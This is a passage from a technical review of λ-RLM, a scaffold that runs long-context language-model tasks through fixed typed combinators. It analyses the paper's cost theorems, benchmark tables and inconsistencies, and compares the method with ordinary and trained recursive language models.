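Accuracy can also fall slowly when searching for one fact. Only the leaf that contains the fact has to be right, and then one merge per level has to preserve its answer. Accuracy is therefore $\mathcal{A}(\tau) \cdot \mathcal{A}_\oplus^d$, which is a power law. If the leaf is right 95% of the time and each merge preserves the answer 99% of the time, the final answer is right 89% of the time after six levels. But the merging rule must pick the right answer over any false alarms from the other leaves, and the fifth assumption only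 covers merges whose inputs are all correct. A longer document also has more places where a false alarm can occur.

### How many pieces?

In their last theorem, Roy and colleagues state that using 2 pieces per split always minimizes cost. They assume that merging $k$ results costs $c_\oplus k$, substitute this into the cost bound, and find the $k$ that minimizes it. Their calculus is right, and the minimum lies between 1 and 2, so the best permitted whole number is the smallest, 2.

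But a cheaper bound isn't a cheaper run. The factor $k$ in the bound's first term is an allowance for rounding the depth up, which can multiply the number of leaves by almost $k$. When the document divides evenly, this waste doesn't occur, and the allowance is pure slack. For a document 64 times as long as a leaf:

| Pieces per split | Levels | Leaf calls | Merges | Results merged in total | Leaf calls allowed by the bound |
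|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 63 | 126 | 128 |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 21 | 84 | 256 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 9 | 72 | 512 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 4,096 |

Although 2 has the lowest bound in the table, it has the highest cost under the theorem's cost function, because the cost of merging is proportional to the total number of results merged.

Rounding can also make splitting in two more expensive. In the published trace, two rounds of halving would leave pieces slightly too long for the window, so a third round would be needed, producing eight leaves instead of five. At the prices that fit the trace, the eight leaves would cost about $0.21 instead of $0.15.

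The detailed pseudocode ignores the theorem. It starts from

$$k = \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{n\,c_{\text{in}}}{c_\oplus}}\, \right\rceil,$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the price of an input token. A comment describes this as minimising the same cost $T(n)$, but the expression it minimises is $n c_{\text{in}}/k + c_\oplus k$: reading a single piece and then merging $k$ results. That would make sense as a rough measure of waiting time when all leaves run in parallel, but as a measure of cost it leaves out every piece except one. The rule also breaks down when ordinary code does the merging. Roy and colleagues treat such merges as free, which makes $c_\oplus$ zero, and the formula then divides by zero. Counting, the task in their own trace, is one of these cases.

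The theorem gives 2, the pseudocode gives a square root, the trace shows 5, and the sample plan on the λ-RLM website shows 8. The trace and the website may differ from each other because they reflect different documents, but that can't explain why they differ from the theorem, which gives 2 for every length and price.

The ablation, a test that replaces one part of the system at a time, adds another contradiction. Accuracy fell when Roy and colleagues picked the number of pieces, $k$, at random between 2 and 100. They say this confirms the theorem, but then blame runs with $k = 2$, which they say had too few pieces and therefore too much context rot. If 2 were the optimum, it couldn't also be one of the bad draws. The theorem is also about cost and has no term for accuracy.

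The explanation also doesn't fit the algorithm. The ablation used the same document length and context window as the trace. With those settings, $k = 2$ produces eight leaves of about 16,400 tokens, while the planner's choice produces five of about 26,200. The shorter leaves should suffer less from context rot. Leaves could only be longer with $k = 2$ if the program stopped after one split, and then they wouldn't fit in the window. The experiment supports the simpler conclusion that the planner's choice beat a random one on this task.

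For a developer, the leaf size $\tau$ matters more than $k$. Once the leaf size is fixed, a single split into $\lceil n/\tau \rceil$ pieces is cheapest if ordinary code can merge all the results at once. More levels are useful when the model does the merging and can't fit all the partial summaries into one call. None of the four theorems addresses the trade-off in choosing the leaf size. Long leaves need fewer replies and cost less, while short ones are less affected by context rot and easier for people to check.

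### From a finished run to a correct answer

The proofs cover the structure of a run and, if replies are capped, its cost. For correctness, they only derive what would follow from an assumed leaf accuracy. The accuracy theorem has no term for the model's choice of task type from the menu. If the model chooses correctly 90% of the time and a wrong type always spoils the answer, even perfect leaves give at most 90% accuracy. The theorem also omits errors from a filter that discards the relevant piece or a split that cuts a letter in half. Both can happen even when the combinators are deterministic and always halt, as the second assumption requires.

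Suppose the company wants a guarantee that all 64 leaves will be right with 90% probability. Each leaf then has to be right with probability $0.9^{1/64}$, or about 99.84%. Checking the replies and retrying the rejected ones helps only if the check is good enough. Liu and colleagues prove that more retries make a step less likely to end with no accepted answer, but do nothing about wrong answers that pass the check. In their model, too, 64 steps succeed 90% of the time only if at most 0.16% of accepted answers are wrong.

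An error rate below 0.16% is hard even to verify. An auditor who checks leaf replies at random would have to find about 1,800 correct ones in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

Voting is a cheaper way to raise accuracy across the leaves. The scaffold can send each leaf to the model five times and keep the majority answer. If each attempt is right 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time, and the probability that all 64 leaves are right rises from 4% to 93%. The number of leaf calls rises from 64 to 320 but is still fixed in advance, so the cost bound still applies. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the lead that the winning answer needs over its rival grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. λ-RLM has no voting step, but a developer could build one from MAP and a merging rule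 that picks the most common answer.

Voting only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate differed sharply between steps of their chains, so a single average didn't describe it. Error rates probably differ between letters too, since some are plain and some sarcastic. If the model misreads a particular letter 60% of the time, a vote of five attempts will be wrong 68% of the time.

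## Do fixed combinators perform better in experiments?

Fixed combinators performed better in the only published comparison, by a wide margin with weak models and a narrow one with strong models. Roy and colleagues tested λ-RLM against an ordinary RLM. λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons, mostly by a large margin, and took about a quarter of the time. But the paper is inconsistent in several places, so the finding that λ-RLM does better is more reliable than the reported size of its advantage.

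### Nine models, four tasks

Roy and colleagues tested a weak, a medium and a strong open-weight model from each of three families (Qwen, Llama and Mistral). Every model did every task three ways: in a direct call, as an ordinary RLM with the prompts from the original RLM paper, and under λ-RLM. One model did all the work in each run, whereas the original GPT-5 experiments gave the sub-calls to a cheaper model. Prompts too long for a direct call were either cut to fit or scored as failures, depending on the model.

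The four tasks share their names with benchmarks from the RLM paper: S-NIAH (100 instances), OOLONG (50), OOLONG-Pairs (20) and CodeQA (23). Inputs ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, except in CodeQA, where they reached 4.2 million. Scores are averages over two runs of each configuration.

| Tier | Model | Direct | RLM | λ-RLM | RLM, seconds | λ-RLM, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 13.8 | 35.7 | 229 | 57 |
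| Weak | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9 | 13.3 | 33.1 | 248 | 61 |
| Weak | Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 9.7 | 28.7 | 270 | 65 |
| Medium | Qwen3-32B | 17.6 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 194 | 47 |
| Medium | Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 49.9 | 177 | 44 |
| Medium | Mixtral-8x22B | 16.6 | 28.1 | 45.3 | 210 | 52 |
| Strong | Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 50.1 | 58.9 | 129 | 39 |
| Strong | Llama-3.1-405B | 27.2 | 55.3 | 57.9 | 112 | 35 |
| Strong | Codestral-22B | 14.6 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 165 | 44 |

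λ-RLM won all 12 comparisons with weak models, 11 of 12 with medium ones and 6 of 12 with strong ones. The average gain over the ordinary RLM fell from 20 points in the weak tier to 16 in the medium tier and 6 in the strong one.

This pattern fits the theory that λ-RLM mainly spares a model the work of writing control code. Codestral-22B, a small model that specializes in code, beat Mistral-7B by 28 points as an ordinary RLM but by only 16 under λ-RLM. The leaf calls still depend on the model, which may explain the remaining gap.

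Roy and colleagues also emphasize that Qwen3-8B under λ-RLM matched Llama-3.3-70B as an ordinary RLM, with averages of 35.7 and 36.1. They call this a statistical tie but report no test. Qwen3-8B was 7 points behind on S-NIAH and 11 behind on CodeQA, but led by 13.5 on OOLONG-Pairs. Llama-3.3-70B scored 49.9 under λ-RLM, so size still helped a lot.

Similarly, Llama-3.1-405B did slightly better overall under λ-RLM only because it scored 21.6 points higher on OOLONG-Pairs. It did worse on the other three tasks, by 3.7 points on average.

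### Speed

λ-RLM was faster than the ordinary RLM in all 36 comparisons. Its running times also varied less: the slowest instance took 4.3 times as long as the fastest, against 8.9 times for the ordinary RLM. Roy and colleagues attribute the speed to running one prepared program, where an ordinary RLM may go through 5 to 12 rounds of writing code. They don't say whether λ-RLM's leaf calls ran in parallel. The official RLM software makes its calls one at a time, so parallel calls alone could account for part of the difference.

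λ-RLM took longer with Llama-3.1-8B (61 seconds) than with Llama-3.1-405B (35 seconds), which is odd because a direct call took only 10 seconds with the smaller model and 45 with the larger one. The two models have the same context window, so λ-RLM should plan much the same calls for both. Longer replies from the smaller model might explain the result, but the paper doesn't report reply lengths.

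Roy and colleagues also don't test whether costs are predictable. They say they recorded the number of model calls for each instance, but they don't publish the counts, and they compare the planner's forecasts with actual costs only in the single worked example.

### Gains and losses by task

The paper's summary by task does not match its own main table of results. The summary puts the average gain at 19.4 points, but averaging the 36 pairs of scores gives 14.3. The biggest discrepancy is in S-NIAH, where the summary lists 17.0 as the ordinary RLM's average. The nine scores average 26.6. (The direct calls average 16.8, so someone may have used the wrong row.)

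| Task | RLM | λ-RLM | Gain | Gain in the paper's summary | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 26.6 | 36.8 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 3.5× |
| OOLONG | 40.0 | 54.4 | 14.3 | 18.3 | 3.7× |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 18.7 | 45.7 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 6.2× |
| CodeQA | 37.0 | 42.6 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 2.7× |

The wins and losses are the same either way. But nearly half of the total gain comes from OOLONG-Pairs, where λ-RLM has a ready-made plan and an ordinary RLM has to write its own. Without that task, the average gain is 10 points.

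These are the seven comparisons that λ-RLM lost, with the explanations from the paper:

| Task | Model | RLM | λ-RLM | What the model's own code did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | Llama-3.1-405B | 52.4 | 49.8 | creative pattern searches |
| OOLONG | Llama-3.1-405B | 63.8 | 61.7 | batch sizes that adapt to the data |
| OOLONG | Codestral-22B | 48.2 | 45.6 | well-chosen loops |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-235B | 58.6 | 54.2 | free navigation of the repository |
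| CodeQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 43.8 | splitting by file |
| CodeQA | Llama-3.1-405B | 62.1 | 55.7 | several passes with backtracking |
| CodeQA | Codestral-22B | 49.3 | 44.8 | splitting by function |

The explanations are plausible, but the paper gives no example runs or counts to support them. All seven losses are between 2 and 7 points, while 28 of the 29 wins are by more than 10.

### What the ablations isolate

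Roy and colleagues then changed one part of λ-RLM at a time, using Qwen3-8B on OOLONG:

| Change | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| random number of pieces, from 2 to 100 | 31.5 | 88.7 |
| task type always "classify" | 41.2 | 65.1 |
| model merges the counts | 43.6 | 108.3 |
| no filter before the leaf calls | 46.8 | 74.2 |
| model writes free-form code | 24.1 | 241.6 |

They conclude from the last row that the combinator library contributes more than any other component. But that row repeats the ordinary RLM's result from the main comparison, down to the tenth of a second, and is not a separate experiment. Going from λ-RLM to an ordinary RLM removes the planner, the prepared plan, the leaf prompts and the merging rule as well as the combinators, so the drop of 24.2 points is the effect of removing all of them together.

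The variant with random piece counts keeps every combinator but loses 16.8 points, which suggests that the planner matters a lot. A better test of the library would give the model the planner's choices and let it write the code, or run the same plan as a plain Python script without combinators. If the plain script did as well, the benefit would come from fixing a good plan in advance rather than from the typed combinators.

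In the row without a filter, the score fell by 1.5 points and the time rose by 12 seconds, even though the plan for OOLONG has no filter to remove. Either the software differs from the plan in the paper, or two identical setups can differ this much by chance. If it is chance, some of the seven losses are barely larger than the noise.

### How much could be chance?

The paper reports no confidence intervals. CodeQA has 23 questions, so each is worth over 4 points, and a score of 45% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 points in each direction. Running everything twice reduces the variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Comparing two scaffolds on the same questions is more precise than this interval implies, but Llama-3.3-70B's 2.6-point loss is still less than one question.

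CodeQA is also multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The three weak models scored 18.5%, 16.7% and 12.3% as ordinary RLMs. Scores this far below guessing suggest that many runs ended without a usable answer. Under λ-RLM, the same models scored 35.2%, 32.8% and 27.6%. The best of these is about eight right answers out of 23, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The higher scores may only mean that the weak models returned a letter more often under λ-RLM.

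The overall result is harder to attribute to chance. If the two scaffolds were equally good, λ-RLM would be very unlikely to win all 12 comparisons with weak models, most of them by 15 points or more, even though the comparisons share the same questions. The evidence that λ-RLM does better with strong models is much weaker, because the wins are evenly split and its advantage depends mostly on 20 pairing tasks.

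### Which benchmarks did they run?

According to the paper, the tasks come from the suite that Zhang and colleagues used for the original RLM. The project's README describes different data under the same names:

| Name in the benchmark script | What the script loads | What the name means in the RLM paper |
|---|---|---|
| `sniah` | Sequential-NIAH | one needle in unrelated text |
| `oolong` | single-document questions from LongBench-v2 | counts over unlabelled trivia questions |
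| `browsecomp` | multi-document questions from LongBench-v2 | research questions over 1,000 documents |
| `codeqa` | code repository questions, from LongBench-v2 or a local file | the same kind of question |

Sequential-NIAH is harder than S-NIAH because the model has to find several hidden items and put them in order. The README lists no data for OOLONG-Pairs, so readers can't check the paper's largest gain with the listed datasets.

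The README may describe a later version of the script than the one used for the paper, but the paper's S-NIAH scores do look like those of a harder test. In Wang's test, direct calls solved every S-NIAH task. In the λ-RLM paper, the best direct score is 35.2, and no model scores above 52.4 with any scaffold. The age of the models may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Other evidence suggests that the tasks came from OOLONG rather than LongBench-v2. The paper's worked example and ablations both describe inputs of 131,000 tokens, the length of the original OOLONG tasks, and the example is a list of trivia questions. The weak models' direct scores, between 10.8 and 14.3, would also be surprisingly low for LongBench-v2, where guessing gets 25%.

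If both scaffolds ran on the same data, the mix-up doesn't affect the comparison between them. But λ-RLM's S-NIAH scores can't be compared with those in the RLM paper, and comparing OOLONG scores across the two papers is risky until someone publishes the exact test items. The mix-up also undermines the λ-RLM paper's claim about how the gain grows with task complexity, because that claim treats S-NIAH as a search for a single fact.

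### Prompts that already fit in the window

A more serious contradiction is in the procedure itself. As published, λ-RLM does not split a prompt that fits in the context window. Five of the nine models have windows of 128,000 tokens, and Roy and colleagues say they ran every benchmark at five equally weighted lengths (8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens). For these five models, λ-RLM should therefore have been little more than a direct call at the four shorter lengths.

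On OOLONG-Pairs, the five models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 when called directly. Even with perfect answers at the longest length, λ-RLM could have averaged only a little over 20, but the paper reports scores from 31.6 to 64.3.

There are innocent explanations. The averages cover only "non-empty" lengths, and perhaps all the OOLONG-Pairs tasks were at the longest length. This seems to have happened with OOLONG, since the ablation at 131,000 tokens has the same score and running time as the supposed average over five lengths. The experiments may also have used a smaller context window than the paper lists. The example command in the README sets it to 100,000 tokens for Llama-3.3-70B, although inputs of 64,000 tokens would still fit.

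The experiment provides little evidence about how accuracy changes with length, because the paper publishes no scores for individual lengths. The paper claims that Qwen3-8B's lead over a direct call to Llama-3.1-405B (35.7 against 27.2) validates a power law for λ-RLM's accuracy, but two averages aren't enough to establish the shape of the curve.

### Was the ordinary RLM a strong opponent?

The baseline looks fair compared with the original paper's results. According to Wang, Qwen3-8B scored 24.0 on OOLONG as an RLM in that paper, and Roy and colleagues got 24.1. Their Qwen3-235B baseline also did at least as well on OOLONG, OOLONG-Pairs and CodeQA as the larger Qwen3-Coder did in the original experiments.

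The Qwen3-235B figures may be wrong, however, because three of them match the numbers Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-5: direct scores of 44.0 on OOLONG and 24.0 on CodeQA, and an RLM score of 56.5 on OOLONG. Three matches are unlikely to be chance, and the simplest explanation is that someone copied figures from the earlier paper into the wrong column. Raw results for Qwen3-235B would show whether this happened.

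The paper also does not state the limits on the baseline's runs. The example command in the README allows eight rounds and a recursion depth of 2. If the experiments used the same settings, some of the RLM runs that needed up to 12 rounds would have ended early, and the extra depth may have hurt performance, as it did for both models in Wang's OOLONG test.

Faults in the RLM software can also lower RLM scores. *$\pi^2$* (2026), a paper about training models on long-context reasoning, found that over half of its RLM results were incomplete because version 0.1.1 of the public package let the context window overflow. Roy and colleagues don't say how many of their baseline runs failed because of software faults.

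The best evidence that the official software leaves room for improvement comes from Lumelsky (2026), in *minRLM*. minRLM is an independent implementation in which the model still writes its own code, but uses far fewer tokens. Lumelsky compared it with direct calls and the official RLM on 12 tasks, with 50 questions each:

| Model | Direct | Official RLM | minRLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 63.2 | 43.3 | 53.7 |
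| GPT-5-mini | 69.5 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.2 | 50.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.2 | not tested | 78.2 |

With GPT-5-mini, minRLM took 25.8 seconds per question against 60.9 for the official RLM, and used 3.6 times fewer tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, it scored 19 points higher, about as much as weak models gained from λ-RLM, even though the model still wrote its own control code. So a better RLM implementation could plausibly have closed much of the gap in the λ-RLM experiment.

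These results warrant caution because Lumelsky built both the system and the benchmark, and the direct baseline for GPT-5.2 was a plain call without step-by-step reasoning, which scored 0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. minRLM also did worse than the official RLM on some tasks. When asked to return a particular function from a code repository, it scored 62%, compared with the official RLM's 96%.

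The code that minRLM's models write also partly follows set patterns. The published samples repeatedly take keywords from the text, collect the passages around them, and pass those passages to a model call. Comments in the code refer to a "structured data pattern" and an "MCQ pattern" for multiple-choice questions. If these patterns come from the prompt, minRLM, like λ-RLM, gets some of its improvement from good plans that a developer worked out in advance.

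The scores can't be compared directly with λ-RLM's because Lumelsky tested different models, and because ordinary code can count the labels in the sample OOLONG task, which has about 6,000 characters of records. minRLM scored 92% on that version with GPT-5-mini, but this doesn't show how well it would handle a list of 1,000 unlabelled questions.

Training is another way to strengthen the baseline. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded RLM runs, which raised its scores by a median of 28% and made it more than three times as fast. In the λ-RLM experiment, a 28% improvement would raise the baseline's average score from 13.8 to about 18, still far below λ-RLM's 35.7, while a threefold speedup would cut its time from 229 seconds to about 76, much closer to λ-RLM's 57. *SEER* (2026) tested this trained model on seven question-answering tasks and notes that RLMs are strongest on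 collections of hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens. Three of the four λ-RLM tasks stop at 128,000 tokens.

### Newer models

All nine models in the λ-RLM experiment date from 2024 or 2025, and models have become much better at writing control code since then. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested RLMs on eight long-context benchmarks with two Qwen models of similar size. The RLM scaffold lowered the average score of the older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 22.6 to 15.3, but raised that of the newer Qwen3.8-27B from 30.5 to 46.1.

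The result for the older model is hard to reconcile with the λ-RLM paper, in which the ordinary RLM beat a direct call in all 36 comparisons, even with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In Lumelsky's experiment, GPT-5-nano also did worse with the official RLM than without it. Different tasks may explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy also suggests that the direct calls in the λ-RLM experiment were unusually weak, perhaps because so many prompts were cut short or failed outright.

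Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab then trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 example runs with synthetic tasks. The average rose to 58.5, and a typical run took 6.5 rounds instead of 18.4. The share of runs that hit the 40-round limit fell from a third to 1%. Training removed much of the waste that λ-RLM eliminates by design, although the model still wrote its own code.

This comparison has the same bias as λ-RLM's. To create the training tasks, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 study a separate sample of each benchmark and propose a program that would solve it. These programs, like λ-RLM's plans, were therefore designed with advance knowledge of the kinds of task in the evaluation.

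That experiment didn't include a fixed-combinator system. The most similar system with published results is Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, whose scaffold manages the context with deterministic operations. They report that it significantly outperforms Claude Code on OOLONG. But they didn't compare it with an RLM, and it differs from Claude Code in more than its control flow.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of the λ-RLM results and no published test of typed combinators on late-2026 models. λ-RLM's lead shrank from 20 points in the weak model tier to 6 in the strong tier, so it may be smaller still with current models, or gone on tasks other than pairing. This extrapolates from nine older models, however, and newer models are better at leaf calls as well as coding, so λ-RLM's own scores would rise too.

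## When does model-written code do better?

Model-written code does better when the right next step depends on information that only appears during the run. λ-RLM picks a plan after the model has read 500 characters and then carries it out to the end, while an RLM can look at each result before it writes the next piece of code.

The combinators themselves aren't the limit. A typed language with branching and fix can express anything that Python can compute. But a developer has to write each plan before the run, and λ-RLM's six plans leave out four things that a model can do in its own code:

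- Choose the next step from what it has just read. If a letter mentions route 14, the model can search for "route 14".
- Backtrack. If a lead goes nowhere, the model can return to an earlier point and try another.
- Split by meaning. Program files consist of functions, but the basic SPLIT cuts at equal lengths.
- Change the batch size midway. If batches of 100 letters come back with missing labels, the model can switch to batches of 20.

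The number of model calls λ-RLM makes is predictable partly because it leaves out steps where the answer to one call decides whether there will be another. A scaffold with such steps can cap the number of calls, but the exact number can't be known in advance. Functional programmers call a computation applicative if its steps are fixed before any of them runs, and monadic if the result of one step can determine the next.

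### Tracing a bug across files

Suppose the bus company's software overlooks late buses around midnight. The fault involves one line from each of three files:

```
report.py    late = [t for t in trips if delay(t) > 5]
delays.py    def delay(t): return minutes(t.arrived) - minutes(t.due)
clock.py     def minutes(s): return 60 * hour(s) + minute(s)
```

A bus due at 23:50 arrives at 00:10. `minutes` turns these times into 1,430 and 10, so `delay` returns −1,420 and the bus never appears in the list. Someone has to read both functions to find the bug, because each looks fine by itself. `minutes` correctly gives the time since midnight, and `delay` would be right if `minutes` counted from a fixed date.

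If the company's code has 400,000 tokens and the model's window holds 128,000, λ-RLM cuts the code into four equal pieces. If the two functions are at random positions, they land in the same piece only a quarter of the time. The plan that Roy and colleagues used for code questions calls the model on every piece and keeps the best answer, so it can't combine facts from different pieces. A final call given notes from all four pieces could combine them. But the leaf call that receives `clock.py` would have to include in its notes that `minutes` ignores the date, one detail among thousands, without any indication that it matters.

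A fixed plan could also check every pair of functions. With 2,000 functions, that is 1,999,000 pairs, and finding a bug that involves three functions would take over a billion checks.

A model that writes its own code can use what it finds to decide what to read next. It searches for "late", finds the line in `report.py` and opens `delay`. It might first suspect the timetable data, read the code that loads it, find nothing wrong and go back. Then it opens `minutes`, whose name it learned from `delay`, and puts both functions into one call with the example of the 23:50 bus. It might read a few thousand tokens in all. Being able to search this way may be why an ordinary RLM beat λ-RLM on questions about code in four of λ-RLM's seven losses.

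Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab published a simpler example of this kind of search in November 2026. A coding agent called Pi had to start at one node of a network, stored in a file of 69,912 lines, and follow four links in a row. Pi could search for each link only after it had found the previous one, and it needed nine rounds. Every step was the same, so a developer could have written the search as a loop in advance. The bug is harder because the next step could be to look up a definition, open a data file or backtrack.

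### Which tasks survive splitting?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the losses from splitting into three factors:

$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{sys}}$ is the whole system's score as a fraction of the ideal score. $\rho_{\text{task}}$ is the fraction of the ideal score that the best possible merger could reach from perfect notes on every piece, and $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is the fraction of this that the real merger keeps from the same notes. $\rho_{\text{model}}$ accounts for the errors in the model's actual notes. If $\rho_{\text{task}}$ is 0.5 and the other two factors are 0.9, the system reaches about 41% of the ideal score. A perfect model would raise that only to 45%, because cutting up the text loses half of the score.

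The experiments used inputs of 128,000 tokens, pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and five models from 2024, including GPT-4o:

| Task | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|
| Look up the value that belongs to a key | little difference |
| Find, say, the fifth-smallest number in a list | improvement |
| Summarize a text | improvement |
| Answer questions about a text | improvement |
| Name a character whose name is masked in a script | scores stay low |

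Identifying the masked character is similar to finding the bug, because clues to who is speaking are spread over the whole script and many are useful only in combination. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens brought mixed and mostly marginal benefits, which is unsurprising if the related passages are far apart.

Xu and colleagues can't observe the three factors directly, so they infer them from how scores change with the size of the pieces. Their sorting of tasks is therefore an interpretation of the results, not an independent test. The improvements also come from giving the models shorter inputs. Newer models handle 128,000 tokens better and may gain less, but the loss in $\rho_{\text{task}}$ remains however good the model is.

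They also prove that splitting eventually beats a single call if the single call's loss, the negative logarithm of its score, grows faster than linearly with length. Under the decay formula that Roy and colleagues use for context rot, this loss grows only linearly, so the theorem doesn't apply to λ-RLM's own model of accuracy. It requires accuracy to fall more steeply, as Xu and colleagues saw in the lookup task beyond a few tens of thousands of tokens.

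Some tasks can be split correctly only if each leaf is asked a different question from the original. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list split into [3, 9, 14] and [5, 8, 11], where the right answer is 5. If each leaf returns its own second-smallest number, the merger receives 9 and 8 and can't recover the 5. Each leaf needs to return its two smallest numbers, so that the merger receives 3, 9, 5 and 8. Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the leaf instructions in this way, and the rewritten instructions did visibly better than ones that told each leaf to solve its part in isolation. λ-RLM uses a fixed template for each task type, so it can make this change only if a developer thought of it.

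### Training models to write better control code

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab argue that an RLM can learn a way of splitting tasks and reuse it on new ones. A task is out of distribution for a model if it is unlike anything the model can reliably do. Such a task can still be *locally in-distribution*, meaning that each model call receives a familiar kind of input that the model can handle. If the bus company's file grows from 1,000 letters to 100,000, the task as a whole is new, but the root model can write the same loop and each call still receives one letter.

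To test this, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, on short versions of six tasks. Only the root model's output counted in the RLM's training. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The scores below are for one model trained on all six tasks together:

| Task | Training length | Test length | RLM before | RLM after | Direct calls after training |
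|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (hidden items) | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 2 | 88 | 1 |
| GraphWalks (links in a network) | up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 30 | 98 | 8 |
| LongBench-Pro (mixed questions) | 32,000 | 256,000 | 26 | 40 | 37 |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 32 | 60 | 32 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 18 | 75 | 28 |
| Ada-LEval (best answer in a list) | 8,000 | 128,000 | 24 | 46 | 36 |

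The tests have only 20 to 115 questions each, but several of the gains are far too large to be chance. A version with a REPL but no sub-calls also did well on the first two tasks, where ordinary code can find the answer, but it scored 0 on OOLONG, which requires judgement on every line.

In two of the published OOLONG runs, the root model wrote almost the same program in training and in the test. In training, it split 787 questions into batches of 20, had sub-calls label them and counted the labels, using 41 sub-calls. In the test, it processed 6,374 questions with 321 sub-calls. Six labels came back as "country", which wasn't one of the six allowed categories, and the model detected them and added them to "location". This didn't change the answer, but a fixed program would have needed a rule for unexpected labels beforehand.

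Strategies also carried over to new subjects. In one experiment, the model trained on ranking tweets by the attitude they implied and was then tested on finding chat transcripts in which an AI had made a particular kind of mistake. It used the same program for both, scoring each document from 1 to 10 in its own sub-call and then sorting by score. In the other two experiments, the model trained on trivia questions and was tested on spam messages, and trained on writing style and was tested on mathematics problems. The RLM generalized best in all three, ahead of direct calls, Pi and the REPL without sub-calls.

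A copied program can also be the wrong one. In training, Pi asked a sub-agent to count two labels in a file that doesn't contain them, got 12 and 1, and happened to give the right answer. On a file eight times as long, it sent the same two requests, got the same numbers and gave the same answer, which was wrong.

The appendix to the paper gives a lower bound on the score on new tasks. If the maximum score is 1, the bound is

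$$J_{\text{new}} \ge 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{train}} - \varepsilon_{\text{root}} - \varepsilon_{\text{exec}}.$$

The three terms are the shortfall in training, the change in the programs that the root model chooses, and the change in how well those programs work. If they are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, the new score is at least 0.75. The bound is useful for comparing scaffolds, though it doesn't explain why the changes should be small. A fixed program is the same on every task of its type, so $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ is zero. But $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ may be larger, because the program may never have suited the task.

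### What RLM-27B learned

Training on short tasks helped much less on a separate suite of eight harder benchmarks, where it raised the average of the stronger Qwen3.8-27B from 46.1 to only 48.5. So Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab built artificial training tasks for each benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a program for the real benchmark, then designed tasks that used different documents but that the same program would solve. For three benchmarks, the researchers replaced the sub-calls with a simulator that looked up the right answers and sometimes introduced errors, which made training runs cheaper. A model given the program as a hint produced example runs, and Qwen3.8-27B learned to imitate the good ones.

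The result is RLM-27B. Its average of 58.5 is 12.4 points, or 26.9%, above the base model's in the same scaffold. The gains are very uneven, and they follow a pattern. The last column counts the test questions that share at least 13 consecutive words with a training question:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Questions with shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE-v2 | 51.4 | 82.0 | 197 of 206 |
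| CTC-Bench | 19.1 | 39.8 | 535 of 535 |
| ExpertLongBench | 53.1 | 71.2 | 350 of 350 |
| CorpusQA | 48.4 | 61.6 | 81 of 81 |
| OOLONG-Real | 33.3 | 43.2 | 232 of 577 |
| LongReason | 85.3 | 90.1 | 0 of 794 |
| OBLIQ-Bench | 13.5 | 15.2 | 0 of 151 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64.8 | 64.9 | 0 of 830 |

The five benchmarks with shared wording improved by 18.5 points on average, and the other three by 2.2. Shared wording doesn't mean the model had seen the answers, since the training documents were different. Many of these benchmarks ask the same question about different collections. The small gains may have other causes, such as LongReason's high starting score, but the pattern suggests that RLM-27B mostly learned which program goes with which type of question, which is what λ-RLM's menu and table of plans provide.

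RLM-27B also used about half as many tokens, 385,000 per run instead of 721,000. The saving came entirely from input tokens. Output rose from 15,000 tokens to 65,000, mostly because of long sub-call replies on OBLIQ-Bench. The bill falls by about 17% if an output token costs five times as much as an input token, but rises slightly if it costs eight times as much.

The experiment didn't include a fixed-combinator scaffold, so it can't show whether RLM-27B would beat λ-RLM, or whether it would beat a library that a developer built from RLM-27B's own programs.

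### Choosing among several programs

A scaffold can also keep the code free and select among the results. SRLM, the method of Alizadeh and colleagues that runs eight model-written programs and takes the most common answer, scores the programs that gave this answer:

$$s(p) = \Big(\sum_t \log \frac{\nu_t}{100}\Big) \cdot \text{Len}(p).$$

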